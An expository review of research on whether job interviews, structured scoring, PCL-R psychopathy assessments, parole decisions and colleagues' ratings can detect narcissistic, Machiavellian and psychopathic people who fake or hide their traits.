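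In a second experiment, 222 people rated videos of applicants who were high or low in narcissism and had European or East Asian heritage. Narcissists of European heritage received the best ratings. Narcissists had an advantage mainly because they praised themselves often. According to UBC Psychology's *Job interviews reward narcissists, punish applicants from modest cultures*, they also made more eye contact, joked more and asked the interviewer more questions. They were no better qualified than the modest applicants, so the raters were responding to style.

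Applicants of Japanese, Chinese and Korean heritage were less narcissistic on average and received fewer "definitely hire" ratings. An interviewer who rewards self-praise will therefore favour narcissists and turn away some capable, modest people. But treating confidence as a warning sign would penalise the many outgoing people who are not narcissists.

Nuzulia and Why (2020), in *When the Dark Shines*, tested whether narcissists also do well in Indonesia, where social norms put more weight on modesty and group harmony. They interviewed 113 final-year psychology students for an imaginary traineeship in human resources and told them to impress. The interviews followed a script and lasted 41 minutes on average. A different professional recruiter reviewed each recording and decided whether to hire the student.

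The recruiters chose 41 students and rejected 72. The students they chose averaged 3.3 on the Short Dark Triad's narcissism scale, which runs from 1 to 5, and those they rejected averaged 3.0. After Nuzulia and Why controlled for the other two dark traits, conscientiousness, intelligence and sex, each extra point of narcissism tripled a student's odds of getting the job. For a student with the average 36% chance, scoring half a point higher (about one standard deviation) would raise that chance to about 50%. Neither conscientiousness nor intelligence made a detectable difference.

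These odds could make a workforce more narcissistic than the pool of candidates it came from. If 20 of 100 candidates are more narcissistic and have a 50% chance of getting a job, and the other 80 have a 36% chance, the employer will hire about ten of the 20 and 29 of the 80. The more narcissistic group then makes up 26% of those hired, compared with 20% of the candidates. An employer who screens out some narcissists with a test could therefore lose part of the benefit at the interview.

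The effect is uncertain, though, because the 95% confidence interval for the tripled odds runs from 1.2 to 7.5 times. Personality also explained only a small part of the recruiters' decisions. Using all six characteristics, the model classified 63.7% of the students correctly, the same as if it had predicted that the recruiters would reject everyone. These results do not apply to vulnerable narcissists, whom the Short Dark Triad does not cover.

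### How the charm wears off

Narcissists also appeal to strangers outside job interviews. Nuzulia and Why cite *Why are narcissists so charming at first sight?* (2010), in which Back, Schmukle and Egloff studied how popular narcissists are with people they have just met. Nuzulia and Why also review research that describes narcissists as confident, outgoing and entertaining. Strangers can notice all of these qualities within minutes and aren't harmed by them.

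People notice a narcissist's less appealing qualities when there is something to share, such as credit for a project. Narcissists tend to mistrust colleagues and show little concern for them, and often fail to maintain good working relationships. An interviewer may enjoy spending 40 minutes with a candidate who tells a funny story about leading a team, but the people who did the work and heard the candidate take credit for it may give a less flattering account.

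Nuzulia and Why report that Ong and colleagues (2016) observed this change in groups, where narcissists received better leadership ratings from their peers before the groups had formed but worse ones afterwards. Paulhus says that boasting normally puts people off, especially when repeated, but that the job interview is one of the few situations where it makes a good impression. Most interviewers don't see a candidate for long enough to change their minds.

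The early advantage may also help narcissists get into positions of power. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Grijalva and colleagues found that narcissists were more likely to be seen as leaders or given the role, but were no better at leading. An organisation that promotes people based on a short interview or presentation is selecting for whether they seem like leaders.

Nuzulia and Why compared 274 Indonesian school principals with 205 teachers. The principals were slightly more narcissistic, averaging 2.9 against 2.7, and the gap remained after allowing for differences in the other traits. Nuzulia and Why took this as evidence that narcissism can help a career in the long term too. But teachers there put themselves forward for promotion, so narcissists may simply apply more often. The researchers also tested the principals after their appointment, so authority could have made them more narcissistic.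 The comparison doesn't show how well the principals ran their schools.

### Psychopathic and Machiavellian candidates

Few studies have measured psychopathy or Machiavellianism and then recorded how the same people did in an interview. In the Indonesian experiment, recruiters were less likely to hire Machiavellian students, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Psychopathy had no detectable effect, but the estimate was so imprecise that each extra point on the scale could have cut a student's odds of getting the job by more than half or multiplied them by more than four. Both scales also had low reliability in this sample, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

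*Thou Shalt not Lie!*, which reports several experiments on preventing faking in interviews, includes a similar test. In a simulated video interview, 102 German-speaking participants, most of them students, competed for three €50 prizes. Trained raters' scores of their answers correlated at 0.13 with Machiavellianism, 0.09 with narcissism and −0.19 with psychopathy, but none of these correlations was statistically significant. The psychopathy result is compatible with anything from no effect to a moderate disadvantage.

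People with these traits report more deception in real interviews, in line with their stronger intentions to fake. *Thou Shalt not Lie!* cites several studies that link faking in interviews to the Dark Triad. In one, Roulin and Bourdage asked 80 Canadian business students about a total of 448 interviews for real work placements. Exaggerating one's qualifications or fit with the organisation correlated at 0.43 with Machiavellianism, 0.37 with psychopathy and 0.26 with narcissism. The correlations with inventing qualifications or experience were somewhat lower, between 0.23 and 0.31.

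How much Machiavellian students exaggerated also varied more from one interview to the next, as you might expect if they adjust their lies to the listener. But this link almost disappeared once Roulin and Bourdage controlled for how much each student exaggerated on average. They did not report who received offers, so we can't tell whether the extra deception worked.

Faking in interviews may not work very well. Buehl and Melchers (2017), in *Individual Difference Variables and the Occurrence and Effectiveness of Faking Behavior*, asked 222 people about their past interviews. Those low in honesty-humility had faked more, with correlations of −0.35 to −0.45 for the four parts of the trait. But the amount of faking was unrelated to the share of interviews that had gone well (−0.03). Weak candidates may fake more because they need to, which could hide a benefit of faking. Candour can also help.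 Among 102 recent job seekers studied by Wilhelmy et al. (2020), those who wanted employers to see them as they really were disclosed more negative information about themselves, and this predicted success.

The emotional coldness of psychopathy might help candidates, because someone who feels little fear may stay calm under questioning. University of Lethbridge's *Deception in job interviews* describes research in which extraverted and unemotional candidates did best. But many people who are not callous also stay calm under questioning. The successful candidates also tended to use honest self-promotion and subtle flattery, so calmness rather than deceit may explain their success.

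Evidence on who reaches management is just as mixed. Nuzulia and Why cite a 2019 meta-analysis by Landay and colleagues that found a weak positive link between psychopathic tendencies and emerging as a leader. They also cite two studies in which psychopathic people were more likely to be managers and one in which they had less leadership responsibility. In their own study, school principals were less psychopathic than teachers. In another study they describe, new acquaintances came to dislike psychopathic people more than they disliked narcissists. The popular idea that psychopaths charm every interviewer therefore has little direct support, although the studies are too few and too small to rule it out for an unusually capable minority.

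### What structure changes

In an unstructured interview, interviewers ask whatever seems useful and form an overall impression. In a structured interview, they fix the questions and the scoring in advance. Buehl, Melchers and colleagues (2018), in *Tell me sweet little lies*, describe how they built one to predict students' success on a psychology course:

1. They collected real examples of behaviour that affected students' success.
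2. They used these examples to identify the qualities that mattered, such as teamwork, planning and persistence.
3. They wrote 20 questions to put to every student. Seven asked what the student had done in the past, eleven looked to the future, such as how the student would handle a given situation, and two asked about the choice of career and course.
4. For each question, they described a poor, a medium and an excellent answer on a scale from 1 to 5.
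5. They trained the interviewers and raters to apply these standards in the same way.
6. During the interview, the interviewer and a second rater took notes and scored each answer independently before moving on to the next question.
7. Afterwards, they discussed any scores that differed by two points or more. The student's result was the average across all 20 questions.

Scoring answers against a guide makes charm less useful. Suppose an interviewer asks how a candidate dealt with a teammate who fell behind. The guide might give 5 points for finding out why and rearranging the work, and 1 point for complaining to the boss. A candidate who complained gains nothing by telling the story amusingly, but can still falsely claim to have rearranged the work.

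Buehl and colleagues cite a 2009 meta-analysis by Barrick and colleagues, in which impression management raised candidates' ratings more in unstructured interviews than in structured ones. Structure therefore seems to make impression management less effective. But the meta-analysis did not separate honest self-promotion from lies, so the effect on lying alone could be larger or smaller.

It is less clear whether structure also makes candidates lie less. *Thou Shalt not Lie!* reviews two studies that seem to conflict. Levashina and Campion (2007) found more faking in answers to hypothetical questions than in answers about past behaviour. In a survey by Bourdage and colleagues (2018), applicants reported less faking when interviews included hypothetical questions than when they did not. Both findings can be true if faking is easier on hypothetical questions than on questions about past behaviour,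 but harder than on familiar questions such as "What is your major weakness?"

Some common precautions did not help. Follow-up questions led to more faking in Levashina and Campion's research, perhaps because candidates had to elaborate on a story they had already begun. In the applicant survey, panel interviews made no difference, and candidates used more insincere flattery when the interviewer was their future boss.

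Buehl and colleagues used their structured interview to measure how much people can raise their scores. They interviewed 111 students twice, at least ten days apart and in random order. For the honest interview, a master's student met them in a kitchen with comfortable chairs and promised them confidentiality. For the other interview, they dressed formally, met a faculty member in a conference room and tried to win a place on an attractive master's course. The top 5% received €50.

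The average score rose from 3.20 to 3.62, an effect of *d* = 1.49. If scores follow a bell curve, an average student who answered honestly while everyone else tried to impress would outscore only about 4% of them. Some of the rise may reflect honest effort or the difference in interviewers, since the faculty member nodded more and followed the script less closely. Scores still differed between the two settings after the researchers allowed for the interviewers' behavior. So the structured format did not stop candidates from raising their scores substantially.

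It is also unclear whether structured interviews remove the narcissists' advantage. The Indonesian recruiters watched scripted interviews and still preferred narcissists, but each made a single decision to hire or reject. In the German experiment, trained raters scored each answer against written descriptions, and narcissism made no significant difference. Scoring answers separately may therefore matter more than asking everyone the same questions. But the German result is compatible with an advantage as large as the Indonesian one, and the two samples differed in many other ways.

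### Do good fakers make good employees?

Some psychologists object that employers should not worry much about faking in interviews. Candidates have to work out what the interviewer wants and present themselves accordingly, and many jobs require the same skills. On this view, an interview that rewards skilled self-presentation measures something useful.

Buehl and colleagues found some support for this. They compared how well the two interviews predicted three outcomes: students' grades, other students' ratings of their academic performance, and "citizenship", such as encouraging fellow students who feel low.

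| Outcome | Correlation with honest interview | Correlation with applicant interview |
|---|---|---|
| Grades | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Academic performance, rated by other students | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Citizenship, self-reported | 0.51 | 0.13 |

Students who improved their scores most when trying to impress also tended to have better grades. They were slightly more intelligent and slightly better at guessing what each question was meant to measure. The faked interview was the better test for an employer who only wants to know who will do the work well.

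The applicant interview, in which students tried to impress, was much worse than the honest interview for screening out dark traits. A student in the upper half on the honest interview had about a 67% chance of being in the upper half on citizenship, compared with only 54% for the applicant interview. Personality, including honesty-humility, explained 20% of the differences in honest interview scores but only 5% in applicant interview scores. The applicant interview was more informative about ability but less so about how a person treats others. The students reported their own citizenship, though, so candour may have inflated its link with honest interview scores.

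Research with employees supports the objection less strongly. In *Shall we Continue or Stop Disapproving of Self-Presentation?*, Ingold, Kleinmann and colleagues put 92 employees through a simulated selection process with a structured interview and a personality questionnaire, and asked the employees' real supervisors to rate their work. Faking on the questionnaire correlated with supervisors' ratings at 0.28 for persistence and 0.26 for organisation, but only 0.07 for assertiveness.

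Candidates who managed impressions more scored higher in the interview. The correlation was 0.35 when candidates reported their own impression management and 0.20 when trained observers rated it from video. But neither measure was significantly related to supervisors' ratings of their work (0.15 and 0.01). Ingold and colleagues acknowledge that even the positive results for the questionnaire may arise because people who present themselves well to an interviewer do the same with their boss, who then rates them more highly than their work deserves.

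Supervisors' ratings also miss much of the behaviour a dark trait screen is meant to detect. Someone can meet every target while bullying junior staff, and a supervisor who sees only the results may give them top marks. *Thou Shalt not Lie!* cites research by Henle and colleagues (2019) in which people who admitted to more interview faking also admitted to much more misconduct at work, towards both colleagues and the organisation. That link is probably inflated too, because people who are candid about faking are also more likely to admit misconduct. Still, a faker who performs well is not necessarily safe to put in charge of others.

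### Can interviewers spot or deter faking?

Interviewers rarely recognise faking. *Thou Shalt not Lie!* describes research by Roulin and colleagues (2015) in which interviewers detected only 12% to 19% of the faking tactics candidates used. Interviewers' impressions of how much a candidate had faked were not significantly related to what the candidate later admitted. Buehl and colleagues add that experience of interviewing or hiring does not seem to help.

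Ingold and colleagues' results suggest why interviewers may still feel sure of their judgement. Two observers spent a day learning to recognise impression management tactics, then rated the videos. On the recordings both watched, their ratings agreed almost perfectly (0.95). But the observers' ratings correlated at only 0.21 with candidates' own reports. Candidates may not have admitted everything, but two people can also agree because they have learned to look for the same misleading signs. Agreement on an interview panel therefore does not prove that the panel is right.

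Roulin and Powell (2018) did somewhat better with a slower method, which they adapted from a technique for assessing witness statements. Analysts check a transcript for 14 features, such as the amount of detail and whether events fit their context. The method distinguished faked from honest answers with up to 63.4% accuracy, whereas guessing would be right 50% of the time if half the answers were faked. Roulin and Powell said it was not ready for employers to use.

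Even perfect detection of faking would be a poor test for dark traits. *A review of applicant faking in selection interviews* (Melchers, Roulin and Buehl, 2020) concludes that most applicants fake at least to some degree. Some fake because they are nervous. *Shake and Fake* (Powell, Bourdage and Bonaccio, 2020) surveyed 202 people after interviews for a research assistant post and found that those with more interview anxiety used more deceptive tactics. Rejecting everyone who exaggerated would exclude many anxious people as well as manipulative ones.

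If interviewers cannot catch faking, they might at least discourage it. For *Thou Shalt not Lie!*, researchers first asked 148 people what would stop them from answering dishonestly. Popular answers included recording the interview and checking its content for signs of lying, having an algorithm analyse the candidate's voice and gestures, and asking questions with verifiable answers. Many people also mentioned a friendly interviewer. The researchers then tested these ideas in three experiments:

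| Experiment | What the researchers tried | Average faking, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 213 people imagining a video interview | Warning about content checks or an algorithm | 2.30 without a warning, 2.31 and 2.28 with one |
| 102 people in a simulated video interview | The same warnings, plus loss of any prize if caught | 1.30 without a warning, 1.35 and 1.40 with one |
| 229 people imagining a face-to-face interview | A friendly interviewer, verifiable questions, or both | 2.48 with neither, 2.35 with both |

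None of these differences was statistically significant. In the first experiment, the warnings made the organisation about 0.7 standard deviations less attractive to candidates, though the simulated interviews did not show this effect.

Warnings might still reduce faking, despite the results of these experiments. Participants reported their own faking, and those in the simulated interviews reported so little that a warning could hardly have reduced it. In an earlier simulated interview, Law and colleagues (2016) found that telling candidates some questions could measure honesty did reduce faking. But people are evidently poor at predicting what would keep them honest.

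Threatening to check answers with referees also hardly changed people's intentions to fake. Bill and colleagues told participants that an employer would verify their answers with people they named, such as former supervisors, and would reject anyone who had lied. *Thou Shalt not Lie!* suggests that verification may work only if the employer uses a source that the candidate does not control. Candidates who choose their own referees can leave out anyone likely to contradict them.

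## Do expert assessors with a full file do better?

An interviewer who has only the candidate's own account usually can't tell when it is false. Assessors who use the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) can compare what a person says with records other people have made over many years. The psychologist Robert Hare developed the checklist for research on offenders, and courts and parole boards now also use it to help decide who goes free.

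### How assessors score the checklist

The assessor interviews the person, reads the file and scores 20 items. Each item gets 2 points if it applies, 1 if it applies to some extent and 0 if it does not, so totals run from 0 to 40. Eighteen of the items form two factors (Schmid, García-López and colleagues, 2025, *Predicting Institutional Violence*). Factor 1 covers the callous-interpersonal side of psychopathy, and Factor 2 the impulsive-antisocial side, including juvenile delinquency and a varied criminal record. The other two items, on promiscuity and short marriages, belong to neither factor.

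North American assessors usually call someone psychopathic at 30 points or more, while many in Europe use 25. In the Spanish prison sample in *Comparison between the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised and the Comprehensive Assessment of Psychopathic Personality*, 39% of inmates scored at least 25, but only 14% scored at least 30.

The file should limit deception because a prisoner cannot change his record by lying to the assessor. Suppose Greg says that he had a quiet childhood and has always held steady jobs, but the file shows two arrests at the age of 14 and a string of dismissals. The assessor scores his childhood behavior and work history from the records. Greg's lies and the charm he uses to tell them also raise his score, because lying and charm are both items on the assessment. By contrast, when Kelsey and colleagues gave jail detainees a questionnaire, the detainees could make themselves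 look less psychopathic than students.

Records help less in judging whether Greg is sorry. *Rater Differences in Psychopathy Measure Scoring and Predictive Validity* examined trained assessors' ratings on a shorter version of the checklist. Differences between assessors accounted for 14% of the variation in scores on the interpersonal and emotional part, but only 4% on the behavioural part. Scores for the traits that matter most for spotting a manipulator therefore depend more on the assessor.

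Skipping the interview prevents a prisoner from charming the assessor in person. In *Predicting violent infractions in a Swiss state penitentiary*, researchers scored prisoners from their files alone, without meeting them, and still agreed closely on the ten cases they used to check agreement. But therapists and guards who did meet the prisoner write much of such a file, so a prisoner who fooled them can still influence the score.

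Assessors who skip the interview may also miss useful information. Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges* describes a comparison between graduate students, who used only files, and licensed clinicians, who also interviewed the offenders. The clinicians' scores varied more, yet predicted later violence better. The clinicians also had more experience, so it is unclear whether the interview or the experience helped.

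### How far assessors agree

Researchers measure agreement between assessors with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between the people assessed. It equals 1 if assessors always agree. In the research behind the PCL-R manual, it was about 0.87 for total scores.

Assessors often agree much less in court. Edens, Cox and Smith, in *How reliable are Psychopathy Checklist-Revised scores in Canadian criminal trials?*, found agreement of 0.59. They warn that the typical error in a score presented to a court is probably much larger than the manual's 2.9 points. If scores vary as widely in court as in the manual's samples, agreement of 0.59 implies a typical error of about 5 points. An offender whose true score is 25 would then have about a 16% chance of scoring 30 or more, compared with 4% under the manual's figure.

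The lowest agreement comes from American hearings on whether to confine sex offenders after their sentences end. Each side can hire its own expert, and Palo Alto University reports that agreement between opposing experts' scores for the same men was only 0.39. Prosecution experts gave average scores of about 24 points, and defence experts about 18. With a gap that large, one side's expert could rate a man as psychopathic while the other's placed him well below the cutoff.

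Experts can favour the side that hires them even when lawyers haven't picked experts known to score high or low. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, the psychologist Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same case files, and misled them into thinking they were working for either the prosecution or the defence. The experts' scores tended to favour the side they thought had hired them, by as much as 0.85 standard deviations. The effect was stronger on the PCL-R than on a risk scale that leaves less to judgement.

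These experts had not met the offenders, so charm cannot explain the drift. The same pressure could affect hiring, although Murrie and colleagues did not test it there. A consultant may read a candidate's ambiguous career history generously if the client is eager to appoint that candidate, or harshly if the client is one of the candidate's rivals.

Evaluators also disagree for reasons other than taking sides. Boccaccini, Turner and Murrie (2008) analysed the scores that 20 evaluators, all under contract to the state, gave to 321 sex offenders. Differences between the evaluators accounted for more than 30% of the variation in scores. In a Belgian sample of forensic patients, agreement between assessments in prison and in hospital was only 0.42.

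But neutral assessors can do much better. *Field inter-rater reliability of the psychopathy checklist–revised* (2016), which used routine assessments of prisoners in Ontario, reports slightly higher agreement between assessors than Hare's own figures. Training may be part of the reason. Palo Alto University's *Evaluator Differences in PCL-R Scores Suggest Need for Training* describes a Texas study of 558 offenders and 14 evaluators. The evaluators differed less when the analysis included only the 11 who had attended a PCL-R workshop.

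In 2020, David DeMatteo and 12 other experts argued that nobody should use the checklist in death penalty cases to predict serious violence in prison, partly because of poor agreement between evaluators in court. Hare, Olver and colleagues (2020), in *The PCL-R and capital sentencing*, replied that the fault lies with evaluators who use it badly. They point out that average agreement in Canadian field studies rises from 0.78 to 0.87 without one outlier. But that outlier is Edens and colleagues' study of criminal trials, the setting where a biased score can do the most harm. Their stronger argument is that the critics also relied on hearings about sex offenders rather than death penalty cases.

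An employer has to use both the checklist and an evaluator, so for screening it matters little which is at fault. Good agreement between two assessors would not rule out deception either, since a prisoner can put on the same act for both.

### Do psychopathic prisoners talk their way to parole?

Parole is a good natural test of whether people can deceive professionals, because prisoners badly want to be released and boards see their records as well as meeting them. *Crime Profiles and Conditional Release Performance of Psychopathic and Non-Psychopathic Sexual Offenders* (Porter, ten Brinke and Wilson, 2009) reviewed the files of 310 men in Canadian federal prisons. The psychopathic men were about 2.5 times as likely as the others to get conditional release.

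*Early release too easy for psychopaths* (Spears, 2010) reports that 90 of the men were psychopathic and that the ratio was similar for sex offenders (2.43) and other offenders (2.79). *Get out of jail early in Canada* (Maclean's) reports that the psychopathic men were back in prison after about one year and the others after about two. The boards had therefore not identified a group that was safer than it looked.

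Porter and colleagues predicted that psychopathic men would win release by "putting on a good show" at their hearings, and they concluded that such men are very good at persuading parole boards. However, their evidence came from files, which record the board's decision but not how convincing the prisoner was. Porter told Spears that boards also receive therapy and case management reports, and that psychopaths are probably performing for everyone. If a therapist believes a prisoner's remorse and writes a glowing report, that report can lead the board to a bad decision even if the prisoner doesn't charm the board himself.

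The difference might also have arisen without any deception. One PCL-R item adds points for a revoked conditional release, and only someone who has been granted release can have it revoked. Past success with parole boards can therefore raise a man's psychopathy score. The item adds at most 2 points out of 40, but that is enough to move some men across the cutoff.

Psychopathic men may also have applied for release more often over their lives, because they had committed more offences and returned to prison sooner. If each application has a 30% chance of success, a man who applies four times has a 76% chance of winning release at least once, about 2.5 times the chance of a man who applies once. This would explain the Canadian result only if the researchers compared how many men had ever won release, rather than the success rate of each application. By law, Canada also releases most federal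 prisoners under supervision after two-thirds of a fixed sentence, so any such releases in the data would not be evidence of persuasion.

If charm were the reason, Factor 1 should predict release better than Factor 2. The Canadian ratio cannot be used to test this because it is based on total scores. Researchers in Massachusetts examined the factors separately in 207 sex offenders from a state treatment centre. Against their expectations, Factor 1 was unrelated to the parole boards' decisions, while men with higher Factor 2 scores were more likely to be chosen for gradual release. Among men who scored high on Factor 2, those who also scored high on Factor 1 were less likely to be released.

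An impulsive, antisocial history seems unlikely to persuade a parole board, so something other than charm probably linked psychopathy with release in Massachusetts. The same could be true in Canada. But Factor 1 includes callousness as well as charm, and a board might favor charming men but be put off by callousness, which would hide a real advantage for charming men. The sample was also fairly small and contained only sex offenders.

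Parole boards may be harder to fool when they have a structured expert assessment. *Influence of the HCR-20, LS/CMI, and PCL-R on Decisions* (Guy, Kusaj and colleagues, 2014) examined 5,181 Californian prisoners serving life sentences with the possibility of parole. Psychologists assessed each prisoner with the PCL-R and two broader risk tools, then rated the prisoner's overall risk of future violence. Boards granted parole to 11%, and prisoners rated low risk were far more likely to get it than those rated moderate or high. PCL-R scores had little influence on the boards' decisions beyond that of the other two tools.

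These boards mostly followed the psychologists, so deceiving the psychologist would have helped a prisoner deceive the board. Parole was most strongly related to ratings from the parts of one tool that cover a prisoner's present state of mind and plans for release. A skilled liar can influence those ratings more easily than a list of past crimes, though Guy and colleagues did not test whether any prisoner did.

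Porter wants prisons to train staff and parole officials to recognise psychopathic people and false emotion. *Is the Mask of Sanity Impenetrable?*, a Swedish study by Pauli, Bermås and Liljeberg, suggests that brief training would not be enough. They gave prison staff a three-hour workshop and asked them to rate 82 men in high-security prisons on 33 symptoms of psychopathy. The staff's ratings were almost unrelated to expert PCL-R totals (a correlation of 0.10). Men in the highest quarter on the PCL-R received lower average ratings than those in the middle, though the difference could be due to chance.

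The staff did notice these traits to some extent, since their ratings correlated at 0.29 with the interpersonal part of the PCL-R. Pauli and colleagues also suspect that some staff had too little contact with the men or did not take the task seriously. But if prison officers can miss these traits in men they guard every day, a parole board should be wary of treating a favourable staff report as independent confirmation.

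### Do the scores predict violence?

Even when an assessor detects a prisoner's faking, the assessor still needs a score that predicts what the prisoner will do. A review of 11 studies from German-speaking countries, with 2,412 offenders, estimated how well the PCL-R cutoff for psychopathy predicts violent reoffending. The cutoff identified 27% of the offenders who later committed another violent offence (sensitivity) and wrongly flagged 12% of those who did not (88% specificity).

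These figures are for predicting violence, not detecting psychopathy. Many violent people are not psychopathic, so even a perfect measure of psychopathy would miss them. Still, the review gives reason not to treat a low PCL-R score as proof that someone is safe, and error rates like these would be a serious problem in a screen for a rare trait.

Predictions about behaviour inside prison are weaker still. DeMatteo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.17 between checklist scores and physical violence in institutions, according to a summary of their statement in Palo Alto University's *What not to use in assessing risk for institutional violence*. If scores and violence both follow a bell curve, a person in the upper half on the checklist has about a 55% chance of being in the upper half on violence. They call the link with serious violence in prison negligible.

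Most of the checklist's predictive power comes from Factor 2, which includes the antisocial items. Schmid and colleagues describe an Argentinian study that followed 153 men for an average of three and a half years after release. If you picked at random one man who returned to violent crime and one who did not, the violent one would have the higher score 64% of the time on the antisocial items, but only 51% of the time, about chance, on the interpersonal items, which cover charm and manipulation.

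The interpersonal side may still matter for some kinds of harm. Schmid and colleagues studied 114 men in a Mexico City prison and found that interpersonal scores did predict violence over the next three months. They also review evidence linking these traits to instrumental violence, which people use to get something they want, while impulsive traits are more closely linked to violence when provoked. A calculating person might also do serious harm without violence, and none of these studies would measure that harm.

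### A candidate without a criminal file

All these findings come from offenders and forensic patients, and most come from men. A successful executive or senior official usually has no criminal record, which makes the PCL-R much less useful. The assessor has little evidence for scoring the antisocial items, which are the test's best predictors, and fewer records against which to check the candidate's story.

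The usual cutoff of 30 also becomes almost impossible to reach. An executive who gets full marks on all eight Factor 1 items, which include charm, lying, manipulation and callousness, has only 16 points. Full marks on the two items outside the factors would bring the total to 20. The other 10 points would have to come from Factor 2, whose five lifestyle items include irresponsibility and a lack of realistic long-term goals. Few people with those problems run large organisations. A ruthless and self-controlled executive could therefore score far below 30 even if the assessor detected every lie.

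Assessors could use a lower cutoff or a different tool. The screening version of the checklist has 12 items, and *Facial responsiveness of psychopaths to the emotional expressions of others* quotes its manual as recommending it outside forensic settings because assessors can score it without criminal records. The interview covers education, work, family and relationships. Another option is the Comprehensive Assessment of Psychopathic Personality, the model behind the Swedish staff ratings. It focuses more on personality than on crime. Experts' scores on it agree well with PCL-R scores among prisoners, but this doesn't show that it works on executives who are trying to hide something.

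Both alternatives solve the scoring problem more easily than the deception problem. Without a thick file, the assessor depends more on the interview, where a candidate can describe a forced resignation as a wish for new challenges. An employer could build a substitute file from personnel records, lawsuits, regulators' findings and checks on claimed achievements. That file would catch some factual lies, but it could miss bullying or manipulation that nobody reported, and a generous settlement may keep a complaint out of it. Researchers who have rated corporate managers on the PCL-R also had to look beyond official records, and used information from the managers' colleagues.

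## Do colleagues and acquaintances see what candidates hide?

Colleagues may remember bullying or broken promises that never reached a personnel file, and a candidate cannot change that past behavior by rehearsing for an interview. An employer can ask colleagues for references or collect ratings from a group of them through 360-degree feedback. Both methods replace the candidate's own answers with those of colleagues, who have their own motives.

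### What observers can judge

Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, proposed a model of which traits are judged better by the person who has them and which are judged better by others. People know their own worries and hopes best because nobody else can observe them directly. Others are better judges of highly evaluative traits, which are clearly good or bad to have, because people have too much at stake to see themselves neutrally. Dark traits are unflattering and often show in how someone treats others, so observers should judge them fairly well.

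The National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010) describes how Vazire tested the model. Participants and their friends rated the participants' traits, and Vazire compared the ratings with behaviour in the laboratory. In the anxiety test, for example, participants told a stern experimenter what they liked and disliked about their bodies, and coders looked for nervous movements on video. Participants judged their own anxiety and self-esteem better than their friends did, but friends judged intelligence and creativity better. Friends and relatives described participants more positively than participants described themselves, but ranked people more accurately on evaluative traits. Vazire did not test callousness or manipulation in this experiment, so the case for applying the model to dark traits is partly theoretical.

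Observers also can't see intentions. A colleague may hear a manager praise a rival without knowing that the manager wants the rival moved to another office. Colleagues have little to report about a patient Machiavellian who behaves well until there is something to gain.

When people don't know what someone is like, they also tend to assume that person shares their own character. *Agreement and Similarity in Self-Other Perceptions of Moral Character* surveyed pairs of people who knew each other well. Their descriptions of each other's honesty-humility and proneness to guilt matched the self-descriptions fairly well, but they tended to assume the other person was like them. A scrupulous referee may therefore wrongly believe that a manipulative colleague is scrupulous too.

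### How closely observers and self-reports agree

In the 2024 meta-analysis *Assessing the dark personality traits with observer reports*, Rico-Bordera, Pineda and colleagues pooled 24 studies of 7,022 people who had described themselves and been described by someone else. The two descriptions correlated at 0.47 for psychopathy, 0.44 for narcissism and 0.41 for Machiavellianism. A correlation of 0.47 means that someone who scores in the upper half on their own report has about a 66% chance of scoring in the upper half on the observer's.

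Rico-Bordera and colleagues had reasoned that agreement might be lower than for the Big Five, where it is typically about 0.30, because people have more reason to play down dark traits. It was higher. But results varied so much that a new study of psychopathy could plausibly find a correlation anywhere from 0.18 to 0.75, and one of narcissism anywhere from 0.04 to 0.83. Some of the samples show how much depends on who the observer is:

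| Observers | People they rated | Psychopathy | Narcissism | Machiavellianism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romantic partners | 188 Croatian men | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Friends | 290 German students | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Prison staff | 199 German prisoners | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Subordinates | 91 German and Hungarian leaders | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Strangers on Facebook | 145 American students | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

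Agreement was higher when observers knew the person better for psychopathy and Machiavellianism, but not clearly for narcissism, perhaps because narcissists show off to everyone. Only the Facebook study used strangers as observers for psychopathy and Machiavellianism, so the contrast between strangers and acquaintances on these two traits depends on that study. A comparison of close and less close acquaintances gave results in the same direction.

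Connelly and Ones (2010) combined ratings of 44,178 people, mostly on ordinary traits, and found that frequent contact made ratings somewhat more accurate, but large improvements required personal closeness. A colleague who has worked beside a candidate for years may therefore judge the candidate's personality less accurately than a close friend would.

There is little evidence on leaders or on sadism. Only 480 of the 7,022 people were leaders, and only the 91 leaders in the table had ratings for psychopathy and Machiavellianism. For sadism, Rico-Bordera and colleagues found a single study, in which agreement between 314 Serbian students and their classmates was 0.36.

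Agreement doesn't prove accuracy here any more than it does with interviewers and expert assessors, since a person can hide the same trait from both researchers and friends. The German prison staff agreed moderately with prisoners' accounts of their own psychopathy, but the Swedish staff whom Pauli and colleagues tested hardly agreed with expert assessors.

Most participants in these studies had no reason to lie, so the correlations mainly show that observers notice traits that people are willing to admit. An employer needs observers who will report a trait the candidate denies, and studies of candid volunteers can't show how often observers do this.

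### Observers who predicted what happened later

A harder test is whether observers' reports predict later events. In *Person Perception and Personality Pathology*, Oltmanns and Turkheimer describe their research on about 2,000 military recruits, who trained in groups of 27 to 53. After six weeks together, the recruits answered questions about their own symptoms of personality disorder. They also named the members of their group who showed each symptom, such as being stuck up. Everyone rated everyone else in their group, so recruits couldn't choose friends to rate them.

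Self-reports and peer reports agreed only modestly, with correlations of 0.30 for antisocial traits and 0.22 for a combination of narcissistic and attention-seeking traits. The researchers then checked who had left the military before their four years were up. Superiors usually order an early discharge because of repeated disciplinary problems, serious conflicts or poor performance. Peer reports generally predicted early discharge better than self-reports. When the researchers combined both kinds of report, the best predictors were peers' reports of antisocial traits and of borderline traits, which include unstable moods and relationships.

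This result supports observer ratings more strongly than agreement does, because the outcome didn't come from reports by the recruits or their peers. But the outcome still favours detecting people who cause visible trouble, since a calculating recruit who stayed out of trouble would have served the full four years and counted as a success.

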